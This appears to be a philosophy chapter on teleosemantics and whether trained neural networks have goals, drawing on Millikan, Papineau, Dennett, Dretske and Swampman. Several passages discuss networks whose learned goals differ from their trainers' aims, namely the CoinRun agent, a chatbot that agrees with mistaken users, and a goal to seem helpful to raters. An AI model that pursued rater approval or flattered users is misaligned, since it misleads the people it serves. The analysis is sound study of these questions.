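According to the simplest teleosemantic theory, a desire is for whatever it has the function of bringing about. Thirst made our ancestors drink, which kept them alive and let them reproduce. Selection favoured thirst because of all these effects, so it is unclear why thirst is a desire for water and not for reproduction. If it is a desire for reproduction, then by the same reasoning every goal a network has is a goal of low loss or high reward. That would save the argument from selection to goals, but it would also imply that people have only one desire, which is to reproduce.

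Papineau's reply relies on the idea of specific functions, which he takes from Neander. The heart's functions include pumping blood and supplying the body with oxygen, but it shares the second with the lungs. If the blood carries no oxygen, the lungs may be at fault while the heart is doing its job. A component's specific function is the most immediate effect it is supposed to have, at the level of analysis where the component first appears as a single unit. Papineau treats desires as components too. The specific function of a desire for water is to get water into the body. The desire has done its job once the water is there, even if the stomach fails to absorb it or drinking it never helps anyone to reproduce.

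The test gives a similar answer for a network. An agent might have an inner state that steers it to coins wherever they are. If the game's scoring breaks down, touching a coin brings no reward, but the fault is outside the network and the state has still worked properly. The state's specific function is to get the agent to coins, even though training kept it because coins brought reward. A network could still have reward as its goal, but it would need a state whose specific function was to increase reward, perhaps by steering the agent towards whatever action it predicts will be rewarded.

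The "most immediate effect" of a desire for water can reasonably be taken to be getting water, even though the desire moves an arm first. Thirst produces different movements on different occasions, such as turning on a tap or walking to a stream, and what they have in common is that they are ways of getting water. The same reasoning would apply to the coin if an agent had various ways of getting it. But the real CoinRun agents ran right wherever the coin was, so "go right" describes the specific function of whatever state drove them better than "get the coin".

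Papineau's test also depends on dividing a system into the right components. Anatomy shows the boundaries between organs, but researchers have to find a network's components by experiment, and there may be no single division that fits all its behaviour. Papineau accepts that content depends on a creature's internal organisation. He doubts that frogs have desires, since separate channels seem to guide their snapping, jumping and avoiding of obstacles. A network made up of many separate reflexes might have no state to which the test could apply.

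### Sweetness without sugar

Specific functions separate the successive effects of a desire, but Kingsbury discusses a case, originally Papineau's, in which sweetness and sugar occurred together. Sugarless candy satisfies a desire for something sweet, yet the function of that desire seems to be to make people eat sugar. In the environment where the desire evolved, sweet things contained sugar, so the desire made people eat sugar, which gave them energy. The sweet taste itself contributed no energy.

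Kingsbury answers on Millikan's behalf by asking which mechanisms use the desire as a representation. The digestive system benefits from sugar but doesn't use the desire, whereas the mechanisms that draw inferences and cause behaviour do. They combine it with beliefs about what is sweet and where to find it, and then perhaps make the person take some chocolate from a drawer. The desire is therefore for something sweet. When it leads someone to eat sugarless candy, the desire has worked properly, but the old correlation between sweetness and sugar in the environment has broken down.

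A network that searches for flashes of light because flashes always came with points has the same structure. The training program used the points to change the weights, but it never used the network's goal state as a representation. The part of the network that chooses actions does use it as one, together with predictions of where the next flash will appear. By Kingsbury's reasoning, the goal is flashes. Under a theory that defines content by selection, then, a network's goal need not be what training rewarded.

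Jerry Fodor suspected that Millikan "sneaked a look" at what a desire is for in order to identify its function, which would make her account of content circular. Kingsbury replies that the function is to bring about a certain state of affairs. Looking at the desire's content is the easiest way for us to discover which state of affairs that is, but looking doesn't make it the function. This answers the charge of circularity but leaves a practical problem. The easy way to find out what people want is to ask them. With a network, engineers may have a complete record of the training, but because flashes and points always came together, they can't tell from the record alone which one the goal state is for. They also have to discover which predictions the network combines the goal state with.

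### Goals that selection never favoured

People want things that nobody wanted in the past. Papineau remarks that selection has favoured no genes specifically for making him desire a new iPhone. If a desire needed ancestors that had succeeded in bringing about the same result, a new desire would have no content. Millikan's derived functions are meant to solve this problem. The chameleon that matches a green none of its ancestors ever met shows how they work, and Kingsbury divides the case into steps:

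1. The mechanism that changes the chameleon's colour has a *direct* function, because earlier mechanisms of this type helped their owners by performing it. The function is relational, since it is to match the skin to the surroundings, whatever they are.
2. When the animal sits on a particular surface, the mechanism acquires an *adapted* function, to produce the pattern that matches this surface.
3. The pattern has a *derived* function. It inherits from the mechanism whatever the mechanism was supposed to achieve by producing it, namely hiding the animal.

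A woman might be the first person ever to want to cross the Atlantic in a bathtub. Selection favoured the human mechanisms that form desires because those desires led people to bring about what they wanted, and this benefited them often enough. In her case, the mechanisms form a new desire from stories of ocean crossings and a wish to be remembered. The desire then guides her planning and movements, so she buys a tub, fits it with a sail and studies the currents. It has the derived function of getting her across the Atlantic in a bathtub, even though no such desire has ever helped anyone and acting on it may kill her.

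By the rule for inheritance, the woman's new desire also has the more distant function of helping her to reproduce, so something else has to explain why it is for this result in particular. Millikan's answer is that desires form a system in which differences between states correspond to differences between results. When a bee turns its dance through some angle, the other bees fly in a correspondingly different direction, so even a dance that no bee has performed before directs them to a definite place. The correct rule for matching dances to places is the one that explains how earlier dances got bees to nectar. Similarly, the woman's desire is made up of concepts that also occur in other desires, such as the desire to cross the Channel in a boat or to sit in a bathtub. The rule that explains how desires made up of such concepts have led to their results also covers the new combination. It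 even covers desires that can't help to bring about their own satisfaction, such as wanting the rain to stop.

A small network can have a new goal for the same reason. Suppose it receives an instruction that names an object by colour and shape. One part turns the instruction into a list of four numbers $g$, which stand for red, purple, ring and star. Another part describes every object in view by a similar list $x$, computes the score $g \cdot x$ by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results, and steers towards the object with the highest score. The trainers reward it for reaching red rings, red stars and purple rings when they ask for them. They never ask for a purple star until training is over. The instruction then produces $g = (0, 1, 0, 1)$, a list that has never occurred before:

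| Object in view | Its description $x$ | Score $g \cdot x$ |
|---|---|---|
| Red ring | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0 |
| Red star | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Purple ring | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 1 |
| Purple star | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 2 |

The network is told to go to a purple star and heads for it. If training confers functions, the part that reads instructions has the relational function of producing whatever list gets the network to the object named. Given this instruction, its adapted function is to produce (0, 1, 0, 1), and that list has the derived function of getting the network to a purple star. If bad lighting makes a purple ring look like a star and the network goes to the ring, it has failed to reach its goal. If instead a fault in the part that reads instructions makes it produce (0, 1, 1, 0), the network's goal is a purple ring. The network achieves that goal when it reaches a purple ring, even though the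 part that formed the goal has malfunctioned.

This result depends on how the network did its task during training. Another network might have learned three separate routines, each triggered by only one exact list. It would have the same record of instructions and rewards, and would behave identically on all three lists. But its past successes would be explained by the three routines, not by anything about colours or shapes as such, so the explanation would not extend to a fourth list. The list (0, 1, 0, 1) might still affect this network's behaviour, but the list would have no derived content. Even a theory based on history must therefore include how the mechanism worked while selection was shaping it.

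Millikan's requirement that a representation belong to such a system also raises a doubt about whether networks with a single, permanent goal represent that goal. An agent that always runs right may have no state that could have taken another value and sent it elsewhere. If so, its tendency to run right is part of its weights and may have a function, but it doesn't represent a goal. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, argues more broadly that teleosemantics and its main rivals explain content only in systems already organised to use representations, and leave open how any system comes to be organised that way. This objection is weaker for the small network, where one can see what reads the list and what difference each entry makes, than for a large model whose inner organisation nobody has fully worked out.

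### The dispute about language models

The small network's lists represent colours because it has to find coloured objects, but many language models have received only text. In 1990 Stevan Harnad compared a system that manipulates symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, which defines every word only with other Chinese words. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask whether a language model is in the same position, since it turns words into long lists of numbers and has no contact with the things the words refer to.

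Coelho Mollo and Millière think that some models have internal states that represent things in the world. On their account, a state represents something if it carries information about that thing, even if only through a long chain of causes, and if selection kept the state because it carried that information. Text can supply the information because the people who write it live in the world and their writing reflects what is there. People also know about quarks and ancient cities only through instruments, books and other people, although Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that a model's complete dependence on such sources is a substantial difference.

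Their main argument that the historical condition is met relies on fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. Fine-tuning is partly meant to make answers factually accurate. States that help the model give true answers persist through this training, and whether an answer is true depends on how the world is. They claim more tentatively that training to predict text may sometimes be enough by itself. Researchers have found that models trained only to predict moves in a board game can encode the positions of the pieces, and that these encodings affect the moves the models predict. Training plausibly kept the encodings because encoding the positions helps the model predict the next legal move. None of this is meant to show that a model understands language or has a mind.

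Some researchers credit models with representations because relations among their internal states mirror relations among things in the world. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) denies that mirroring is enough, but allows that it could ground content about the world if the model exploits it in a way that explains its success at a task. On this view, whether text-only models do this is an open empirical question.

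*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML 2026, accepts the teleosemantic framework for the sake of argument but draws a less generous conclusion. It argues that training on text gives a model states that represent which words occur together, and that fine-tuning then redirects these states towards human beliefs, as people express them in texts and in their ratings of answers. It adds that a model can be competent about the world, at least in the sense of understanding it, without representing it.

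Suppose that human raters judge answers to 1000 questions and are mistaken about 30 of them. A model that always gave the true answer would win approval 970 times, while one that always gave the answer the raters believed would win it all 1000 times. This training favours matching the raters' beliefs, so a consumer-based theory should count what the raters believe as the condition for success. The argument is strong for this kind of fine-tuning, but it doesn't cover all training. If a model is rewarded when a program it has repaired passes a set of tests, the reward depends on what the program does, even if every human expert expected it to fail. A state that helps with both tasks may represent the fact itself, just as the state of the more versatile kimu may represent red.

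Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, accepts that training is selection but asks what it selects for. A frog that misses flies goes hungry, so its states are tested against the same world they represent. A language model is tested on whether its words are acceptable to raters. The raters have contact with the world, but the model receives only a number that makes similar text more or less likely. Cojocariu argues that the model gets its link to the world from the raters.

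Cojocariu's best example is a colony on Mars that has brought a language model from Earth. The settlers' use of "outside" and "heavy" changes as they live with a deadly atmosphere and weaker gravity. The model keeps recommending going outside for fresh air until someone trains it on new text. Cojocariu concludes that the model's states track text about a world rather than the world itself.

The example shows that the model is out of date, but Cojocariu needs to show more than that. Advice to get some fresh air outside is dangerously wrong on Mars, and it can be wrong about the air there only if it is about air. A settler who had slept through the journey and never heard of the Martian atmosphere might say the same thing on waking. The standard theory also doesn't require the system that represents the world to be the one whose contact with the world supplied the test. Cojocariu presents this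 requirement as one that nobody had to state while all the examples were animals. He may be right to add it, but then he needs a reason to exclude models that does not also exclude much of what people learn from testimony. His reason is that words refer for people because each person has already encountered things in experience, before and alongside language. That is a substantive theory of reference, and someone can accept teleosemantics without accepting it.

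### What carries over to goals

Nearly all of this dispute concerns descriptive states, such as one that tracks a piece's position on a board. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models represent the world, but they find only suggestive evidence that the models have the plans for action that beliefs and desires require. A model could represent the world in detail and still have no state whose function is to change anything.

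Coelho Mollo and Millière's informational condition can't apply to goals as it stands. A state can carry information about a piece on the board, but a goal can be about a purple star that may be in a room the network hasn't entered, or a bathtub crossing that has never happened. Goals are linked to such things indirectly, through the descriptive concepts that make them up, so any limit on a model's descriptive states also limits its goals. If its concept of a cured patient represented only patterns of words, a goal made from that concept could not be to cure anyone, but at most to produce the sort of text that goes with cures.

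The point about human beliefs applies similarly to a network's goals. Suppose that training rewards a model whenever raters judge that it has helped a user, and that it develops a goal we would like to call "help the user". The ratings don't determine whether the goal is to help or to seem helpful to a rater. Kingsbury's treatment of sweetness suggests that the goal is to help if the part of the model that chooses actions combines it with predictions of what would benefit the user, and to get a good rating if that part combines it with predictions of the rating. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that a model's training is so unlike a human life that the contents of its representations may not match human concepts at all. If so, its goal might be some third thing that has usually gone together with both helping users and pleasing raters.

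The objection that models have only second-hand contact with the world is weaker against systems trained to act. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention robots that learn from a combination of images, instructions and records of movement, such as Google's Gemini Robotics. At least some of these robots' internal states persisted in training because they helped the robot choose actions that brought about a certain state of the world, which is the kind of selection a directive state needs. Much the same is true of a model that learns to repair programs by running them.

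A prompt may also give such a model a goal that no trainer used, much as the small network was told to find a purple star. If training gave the model a general mechanism for turning instructions into results, the new goal can have a derived function and a definite content without further changes to the weights. But many current systems combine a language model with stored notes, a planning component and other programs, and Coelho Mollo and Millière ask which of these carries the content. The goal may be written in the notes, while the mechanism that acts on it is in the model. On Millikan's account, the sentence in the notes can be the representation and the model its consumer, in which case neither contains the goal by itself.

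## Dennett's design stance and the purposes of designers and users

Daniel Dennett, like some other philosophers, sees no harm if nothing settles whether a frog's visual signal is about food or about small, dark, moving things. In his view, people attribute functions and beliefs to a thing to predict and explain it, and when two attributions do this equally well, there is nothing left to disagree about. He applies this view to both machines and people. If he is right, it is a mistake to look for a trained network's real purpose beyond what the best interpretation of it can supply.

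### Three ways to predict a chess program

In 1971 Dennett used a chess-playing computer to distinguish three ways of predicting what a thing will do, which he called stances. From the *physical stance*, one calculates the computer's next state from its present physical state and the laws of physics. This works in principle, but tracing the currents through every circuit would take much longer than the game.

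Taking the *design stance* toward a computer means assuming that it will do what its makers designed it to do. Suppose a simple chess program looks four moves ahead, counting both players' moves. It adds up the pieces on each side, at 9 points for a queen, 3 for a bishop and 1 for a pawn, and chooses the move that leads to the best balance. Someone who has read the program can work out its next move on paper without knowing anything about circuits.

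The *intentional stance* treats the computer as a rational player that knows the position and wants to win. An opponent who attacks the computer's queen with a pawn expects the computer to move the queen. This prediction takes a second and requires no knowledge of the program, so people usually play against computers this way. Dennett remarked in 1971 that the best chess programs were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance.

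The two quicker stances rely on assumptions that can be false. The design stance assumes that the computer has a design, that the person predicting its moves knows that design, and that the computer works. If a memory chip burns out, the text of the program no longer predicts the moves, and a technician has to return to the physical stance to find out why. If the programmer instead mistyped the queen's value as 90 rather than 9, the computer does what the program specifies but not what the programmer meant, and the prediction depends on whether one treats the program or the programmer's intention as the design.

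The intentional stance can fail even when the program works as designed. Suppose the opponent has trapped a chess program's bishop and will capture it on the fourth move. The program can delay the capture until the sixth move, beyond its search depth, by advancing a pawn that the opponent must take first. Its calculation now shows a loss of 1 point instead of 3, so it gives up the pawn and then loses the bishop anyway. A rational player would have kept the pawn, but anyone who had read the program could have predicted the blunder.

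Trained networks are harder to predict from the design stance because engineers write only part of the design and leave the weights to training. Someone who assumed that the CoinRun agent was designed to get the coin would have predicted its behavior well until the coin moved, and then been wrong even though there was no hardware fault or typo. The predictions would have stayed correct if they had assumed it was designed to run right. The design stance provides no way to choose between these assumptions before the coin moves.

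### A coin detector in Panama

In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, Dennett (1988) describes a device in an American drinks machine that accepts quarters and rejects most other objects. Whenever it accepts something, it enters an internal state he calls Q. A worthless metal disc of the right size and weight affects the mechanism exactly as a quarter does, so it also puts the device into state Q. According to Dennett, the device is a quarter detector rather than a quarter-or-disc detector only because its designers, owners and users want it to detect quarters, which is why accepting the disc seems like a mistake.

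Somebody then ships the device to Panama and installs it in a drinks machine. American mints struck the Panamanian quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as quarters, and standard vending machines can't tell the two coins apart. The device accepts quarter-balboas, as its new owner wants, and an American quarter now counts as a fake. Nothing inside the device has changed, but the state that used to mean "quarter" now means "quarter-balboa".

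Dennett also considers the first coin that the device accepts in Panama. He agrees with Millikan that the meaning of this acceptance depends on how the device got there. If the holder of the local Pepsi franchise chose the device for its ability to detect quarter-balboas, detecting them is its function from the start. If the device arrived by mistake, the first acceptance means nothing, though the device can acquire the new function as soon as someone notices that it is useful and starts using it.

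When Dennett raised this example in a discussion, Jerry Fodor replied that it was irrelevant. Fodor agreed with John Searle that machines have only derived *intentionality* (the property of being about something), which they get from the people who use them. Human thoughts, on this view, have original intentionality that does not come from anyone else. Suppose a man travels to a planet whose "horses" look just like ours but belong to a different species. He sees one and thinks he has seen a horse. A believer in original intentionality holds that he has either made a mistake or formed a new and correct thought, even if nobody could ever find out which. Dennett thinks the man is in the same position as the coin detector, and that there may be no fact about which of the two happened.

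### The robot that protects a sleeper

Dennett supports this with a story about someone who wants to see the year 2401 and can survive until then only by sleeping in a refrigerated capsule. The sleeper's descendants may not want to look after the capsule for four centuries, and a fixed building to house it might end up in the path of a new motorway. So the sleeper builds a giant robot to carry the capsule, find energy and avoid danger. The robot has to make its own plans because the sleeper will be unconscious. Other people may have built such robots too, so it must also be able to compete, bargain and form alliances with them.

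A robot like this will develop goals its owner never thought of. It may spend a century on an ill-advised project, or another robot may persuade it to abandon its mission. Yet the owner built it only to keep the capsule safe until 2401.

Anyone who denies original intentionality to every artifact must deny it to the robot, however well it plans and however fluently it explains itself. Dennett argues that people are in the same situation. Richard Dawkins had described organisms as survival machines that natural selection built to preserve genes. People can disregard their genes' interests, as the robot can disregard its owner's, but people would not exist without those interests. Dennett concludes that human purposes are real, but derive from natural selection just as the robot's derive from its makers. The series of derivations ends with natural selection, which favours designs for reasons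 it never represents.

Dennett acknowledges a weakness in the comparison, which is that the robot's owner literally has purposes, while talk of a gene's interests is a metaphor. A believer in original intentionality could therefore accept the whole evolutionary story and say that it explains how original purposes arose. On this reading, the robot's purposes came from a mind that already had some, while people's purposes did not, since natural selection has no purposes. A trained network has both kinds of origin, because its engineers had intentions and its weights come from an automatic procedure that had none.

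The robot example is useful for thinking about goals whichever side is right about intentionality. The robot's ability to form plans comes entirely from its owner, yet its plans can still endanger the capsule. Similarly, all of a network's goals might come from training without the training objective being among them.

### Whether a deeper fact settles function

Many animals have visual mechanisms that respond strongly to patterns with symmetry around a vertical axis. Valentino Braitenberg suggested that before there were church fronts and suspension bridges, almost the only thing that looked like this was another animal facing the viewer. The mechanism could therefore be for detecting symmetry, for detecting that someone is looking, or for detecting predators, rivals and mates. Dennett thinks evidence about how the mechanism normally works can support some of these descriptions over others.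 But if several remain well supported, he thinks there is no fact about which is correct, because a mechanism produced by natural selection comes with no manual stating its purpose.

Dennett doubts that a manual would help us work out a thing's function. An inventor might set out to make a pocket watch and produce a hopeless watch that is a superb paperweight, and the inventor's plans would not tell us how best to regard it. Dennett says the same of the Pepsi franchise holder in his own example, who may be a fool. He recommends working out a thing's function from what it does well, not from what anybody said about it. This is hard to reconcile with his treatment of the first coin in Panama. The device detects quarter-balboas equally well whether somebody chose it or sent it by mistake, but he says that whether it has that function depends on the choice.

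The recommendation also makes failures harder to identify. The CoinRun agent is good at avoiding hazards while running right. If that is its function, it performs the function perfectly when it runs past the coin, and we can no longer say that anything has gone wrong with it, only that it didn't do what its makers wanted.

Dennett links his doubts about a deeper fact to W. V. Quine's thesis that translation is indeterminate. On this thesis, rival translations of a language can fit all the evidence, and nothing makes one of them correct. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* objects that Quine's thesis has almost nothing to do with Dennett's serious interests, and that siding with Quine gives him unnecessary opponents.

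Dennett counts Millikan as an ally, but her definition of function gives realists a reply to him. She defines functions by past events, and what happened in the past does not depend on which interpretation anyone now finds useful. The plates along *Stegosaurus*'s back could have had a function even if nobody can discover what it was. A realist can also accept what Dennett says about the coin detector, since its American builders and its Panamanian owner each gave it a function at some point in its history. Just as a child becomes an adult at no exact moment, a device that gradually comes to be used for something new can acquire a new function even if there is no exact moment when it does.

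This reply establishes that there are facts about history, but those facts don't always determine a single function. The symmetry detector, like the frog's visual mechanism, had a chain of useful effects, so a realist still needs a principle for choosing among them, such as Neander's or Papineau's. Dennett may therefore be right that some questions about function have no unique answer, even if he is wrong that interpretation is all we have to go on.

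Fred Dretske defended realism differently, by distinguishing the functions that people assign to a thing from those it acquires through its own learning. In a letter that Dennett quotes, Dretske allows that people could build an artifact that *acquired* original intentionality, though "not one that (at the moment of creation, as it were) had it". The survival robot's first years of experience might be enough. This position is more permissive than his 1993 statement that nothing artificial could be genuinely intelligent, and it seems to allow original intentionality in neural networks, which get their abilities by learning.

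Dennett borrows an objection from Fodor. Dretske's account requires a learning period, in which a state acquires its meaning, and a later period in which the state can be mistaken, but nothing marks where the first period ends. This is a good objection for animals, which never stop learning. It is weaker for many neural networks, because engineers stop changing the weights on a particular day, although they may fine-tune the network later. Dennett adds that if learning can give a state its function, natural selection can do the same for innate states over many generations. Dretske resisted this extension to innate states, but Millikan has no reason to.

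### Whose design counts

The people who built the coin detector knew what each part was for. One company may design a trained network, another may build a product around it, and millions of people may use that product for their own purposes. The organisers of the Center for Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence's *Workshop on Functions and Representations in AI Systems*, planned for November 2026 in Copenhagen, ask whether theories of artifacts might suit AI models better than theories developed for organisms.

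Hurshman argues in *Do opaque algorithms have functions?* (2024) that the parts of opaque networks have no functions derived from intentions. An engineer who fits a rubber blade to a windshield wiper believes that the rubber will sweep water off the glass, and that belief is part of why the blade is there. No engineer had such a belief about the pattern of activity in AlexNet that correlates with pandas. Training produced the pattern, and perhaps nobody has looked at it.

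Iwan Williams of the University of Copenhagen answered this argument at the July 2026 meeting of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology. In *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (Williams 2026), he proposes that intentions can give a part its function indirectly. His definition has two steps:

1. An AI system has the *deployment function* of doing something if people design it, deploy it or use it to do that.
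2. A component has the function of doing F if, by doing F, it contributes to the system's deployment function.

The second step does not require anyone to know that the component exists. Williams draws an analogy with ancient Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans couldn't have conceived of these structures, but they intended the concrete to withstand the sea. Williams holds that the minerals had the function of forming the plates, because the plates contributed to what the Romans wanted. Similarly, the panda pattern can have the function of detecting pandas if it helps AlexNet do what people use the network for.

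Williams thinks deployment functions share the main advantage of selected effects, which is that they allow for malfunction and misrepresentation. A Cummins function is only a part's role in some capacity of a system, whereas people's purposes provide a standard the system is supposed to meet. If a chatbot's job is to answer factual questions, a component that helps by tracking dates misrepresents a date when it gets one wrong.

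This works for occasional errors. If the component tracks the date correctly in 95 questions out of 100, it contributes to the chatbot's answers by tracking dates, and in the other five it fails to perform that function. It is less clear what Williams can say about a component that never worked. Such a component contributes nothing, so by the second step of the definition it has no function to fail at. Wright's formula had the same trouble with a heart that cannot pump. Williams describes a malfunctioning component as one that fails to make its *characteristic* contribution, which suggests a comparison with others of its kind. We can compare a bad batch of concrete with good batches, but every exact copy of a network has the same weights and therefore the same fault. We would have to compare the network with an earlier version, which means relying on history.

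### Whether deployment functions fit interpretability research

Williams's main argument for preferring deployment functions to training history is that deployment functions better fit the work of interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of networks. These researchers want to predict and correct failures and build models that serve people better. Williams infers that when they say a component represents something, they usually want to explain how it contributes to the tasks people now use the model for. He says this contribution may differ from what the component did during training.

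Part of this is plausible. According to Rabiza, researchers explain opaque systems by identifying relevant components, such as neurons, layers or circuits, and working out their roles by decomposition. They can do much of this without a record of the training. But they can also do it without knowing what anyone uses the network for, as long as they have chosen some capacity to explain. This practice therefore fits Cummins functions at least as well as deployment functions. Williams can reply that researchers talk about errors, and Cummins functions leave no room for them. But researchers could call an answer wrong because it is false, without implying that any component was supposed to prevent it.

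Components that make a model worse at its job are harder cases for Williams. Suppose a chatbot for factual questions contains a pattern that tracks what the user believes, and the chatbot relies on this pattern to agree with users who are mistaken. Researchers looking for failures would want to find the pattern, and they would naturally describe it as representing the user's opinion. But the pattern does not help the chatbot answer questions correctly, so it has no deployment function and, on Williams's account, does not represent that opinion.

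Training history can supply the content. If human raters preferred answers that agreed with them, training would have strengthened the pattern because it carried information about people's opinions. A defender of deployment functions could say that people also use chatbots for pleasant conversation, and that the pattern contributes to this. That may be true of some chatbots, but a company might deploy one purely for reference, and the pattern would work the same way. When the role that training gave a component differs from how people use the network, researchers often need to know about that difference to predict a failure.

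They may also need the history to understand a component that does very little. Ranadive and colleagues had to look at the first epoch of training to explain the class-selective neurons in the early layers of image classifiers, because the finished networks hardly depended on those neurons.

Deployment functions are better suited to deciding what should count as an error. A hospital that uses an image classifier to find tumours is right to treat a missed tumour as a failure, even if the doctors who labelled the training images would have missed it too. But this purpose belongs to the hospital. Similarly, farmers keep cats to protect their grain, but a cat that catches mice in the barn is not trying to protect grain. Williams offers deployment functions as an account of what a network's states represent, and does not claim that they are the network's goals.

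### A chatbot with several purposes

Suppose a company trains a network to predict text, fine-tunes it on human ratings and releases it as a chatbot for answering factual questions. A user asks whether the Great Wall of China is visible to the naked eye from the Moon, and the chatbot answers yes, which is false. Suppose also that most of the relevant training text repeated this myth and most of the raters believed it.

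| Source of the function | What the chatbot is for | Is "yes" a failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Training history: text prediction | Continuing a text as its writer would have | No |
| Training history: human ratings | Giving answers that raters approve of | No |
| Designers' intentions | Giving true answers | Yes |
| Use by a student who is checking a fact | Giving a true answer | Yes |
| Use by a teacher who needs wrong options for a quiz | Giving a believable falsehood | No |

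Training history alone gives the chatbot two functions. Someone who counts only recent selection would choose the function that came from the ratings. But a model can keep many dispositions from the earlier stage that the ratings never affected. If the raters had checked their facts, the second row would have agreed with the third.

Dennett would presumably not insist that only one row is correct. An engineer who wants to predict the chatbot's next answer should look at the first two rows, because the training they describe produced the weights. A customer deciding whether to complain has good reason to look at the third.

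The student and the teacher might ask their question at the same moment and get the same answer from the same weights. The answer serves only one of them, as often happens with tools. But if the chatbot had a goal of its own, that goal could not differ between the two conversations unless the network's inputs differed. The teacher can change the inputs by typing that she needs wrong answers, and her instruction then affects what the network does. If she doesn't mention her purpose, it still gives the chatbot a different deployment function, but it doesn't affect how the chatbot chooses its words. The designers' wish for true answers also has no effect on the network until they act on it, for example by hiring raters who look things up and then retraining the network.

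## Whether training history matters once the weights are fixed

Once engineers stop training a network, its past affects its behaviour only through the weights. A second network with the same architecture and weights will respond identically to every input, even if its weights came from different training or from luck. If goals depend on history, the two networks could have different goals, or one could have a goal and the other none, without ever behaving differently. Many people find that hard to accept, and the best-known objection of this kind is about a person rather than a network.

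### A person with no past

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by chance, turning the matter there into an exact duplicate of him. This duplicate, Swampman, walks out, speaks English and greets Davidson's friends. He has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so on a selected-effects theory his heart has no function. If the content of thoughts depends on such functions, as teleosemantics holds, he has no thoughts either. Davidson accepted that Swampman would have no thoughts, because Swampman had never encountered the things his words seem to be about. Critics of teleosemantics think Swampman obviously would have thoughts, and conclude that the theory is false.

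Hundertmark (2023), in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, treats Swampman as the most serious threat to historical theories but also lists other objections. One is that we often don't know the relevant history, which matters less for networks whose makers kept records. Another is that content fixed by the past seems unable to cause anything in the present, and a network with fixed weights is a clear example. A defender can reply that history still explains why the network has weights that work. A difference in history can also be real even when it doesn't change present effects, as with a real banknote and a perfect forgery that buys just as much.

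Ruth Millikan accepts that Swampman has no beliefs or desires. On her theory, he resembles a person the way oar-shaped driftwood resembles an oar. Fred Dretske tried to make such verdicts easier to accept by imagining a whirlwind that assembles an exact duplicate of his Toyota. The duplicate has a fuel gauge, but Dretske denies that it represents the fuel, because nothing gave it the function of showing how much is in the tank.

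David Papineau questions whether an imaginary case can count against teleosemantics. We can imagine a liquid that looks, tastes and behaves just like water but has a different chemical composition. This doesn't refute the claim that water is H₂O, because that claim is about the stuff in actual rivers. Papineau thinks teleosemantics is likewise a claim about what representation is in the actual world. Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, argues that this reply fails because one can make the same objection using only real organisms.

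Nicholas Shea concedes less to the critics. According to Landau and Keren's *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), Shea holds that Swampman's states have no settled content at first but acquire it as Swampman interacts with his surroundings and learns from feedback. Landau and Keren think this matters for language models, which have learned a great deal but have no evolutionary history. The view helps less with a network that gets its weights by chance and never learns, because its states would never acquire content, however well the network worked.

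Such a network need not be very unlikely if it is small enough. The three-weight network gives the right output whenever $w_1$ and $w_2$ add up to 1. If a program sets each of them at random to one of the eleven values 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, this happens on average once in 11 attempts. Training a network that starts this way leaves its weights unchanged, because the error is already zero. Shea would have to decide whether training stabilises weights that it leaves alone but would have corrected if they had been wrong.

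### Copies and mimics

Companies train a language model once and then run copies of its weights on thousands of machines. Unlike Swampman, who resembles a person only by chance, these copies were made from something that worked, and somebody made them because it worked. They therefore satisfy Millikan's first condition for having a function better than the original weights do. Descent also lets us call a faulty copy defective, as it does with a diseased heart. For example, a three-weight network is defective if it outputs 0 instead of 1 because a copying error changed $w_1$ from 0.5 to −0.5.

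Butlin says that his claims about agency concern particular implementations, not algorithms. But a newly started copy of a trained network has not itself learned anything. If an agent must have done its own learning, then moving the network's file to another computer would turn an agent into a non-agent, which seems absurd. Butlin could avoid this by counting the learning that produced the file as part of the copy's history.

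He explicitly holds that a network remains an agent after its training ends. He considers the alternative that agents are things with the capacity to learn from the later effects of their outputs. Under that definition, an untrained network would be an agent but a frozen one would not. He prefers to define agents by their actions and actions by their causes, so a frozen network still counts as an agent because its outputs have the right kind of cause.

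Butlin reaches a different conclusion about networks trained to imitate others. Suppose the two-room program has learned to walk through the door and open the box. Engineers record its choices and use them as labels to train a second network by supervised learning. The second network then does whatever the first does, but Butlin denies that it is an agent. Its training rewarded it for matching the labels and took no account of where the door led. The value of reaching the box explains its behaviour only by explaining why it was given those labels.

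This difference matters while both networks are still learning. If someone empties the box, the first network makes a few useless trips and then switches to the lever, while the second keeps choosing the door as long as its labels mark the door as correct. Once both are frozen, both keep choosing the door and differ only in their histories.

Other historical theorists may well disagree with Butlin about the mimic. Its choice of the door copies earlier choices that led to the box, and the engineers copied those choices because they scored well. On Millikan's theory, the mimic's choice could therefore have the function of reaching the box. If supervised training happened to give the mimic exactly the first network's weights, Butlin would have to say that a network that got these weights from a file is an agent but one that got them by training on labels is not. That is tolerable if calling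 something an agent only identifies the standard that applies to its behaviour, but not if its agency is supposed to explain what it does now. Mimics are common in practice, since engineers often train a small network on the outputs of a larger one.

### One set of weights from two objectives

Suppose one team trains a CoinRun agent with a reward for touching the coin. Another team gives the same reward for reaching the spot beside the end wall, where the coin always is. Both teams keep the coin on the screen and use the same starting weights, levels and random numbers. The training program then receives the same data in both runs, including every reward at the same moment, so it makes the same updates and ends with identical weights.

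In the first run, touching the coin caused the reward, while in the second, reaching the spot did. By Elliott Sober's test, training selected the first agent for getting the coin and the second for reaching the spot. If someone then moves the coin, both agents run past it. A selected-effects theorist should say that the first agent has failed to perform its function and the second has performed its own perfectly.

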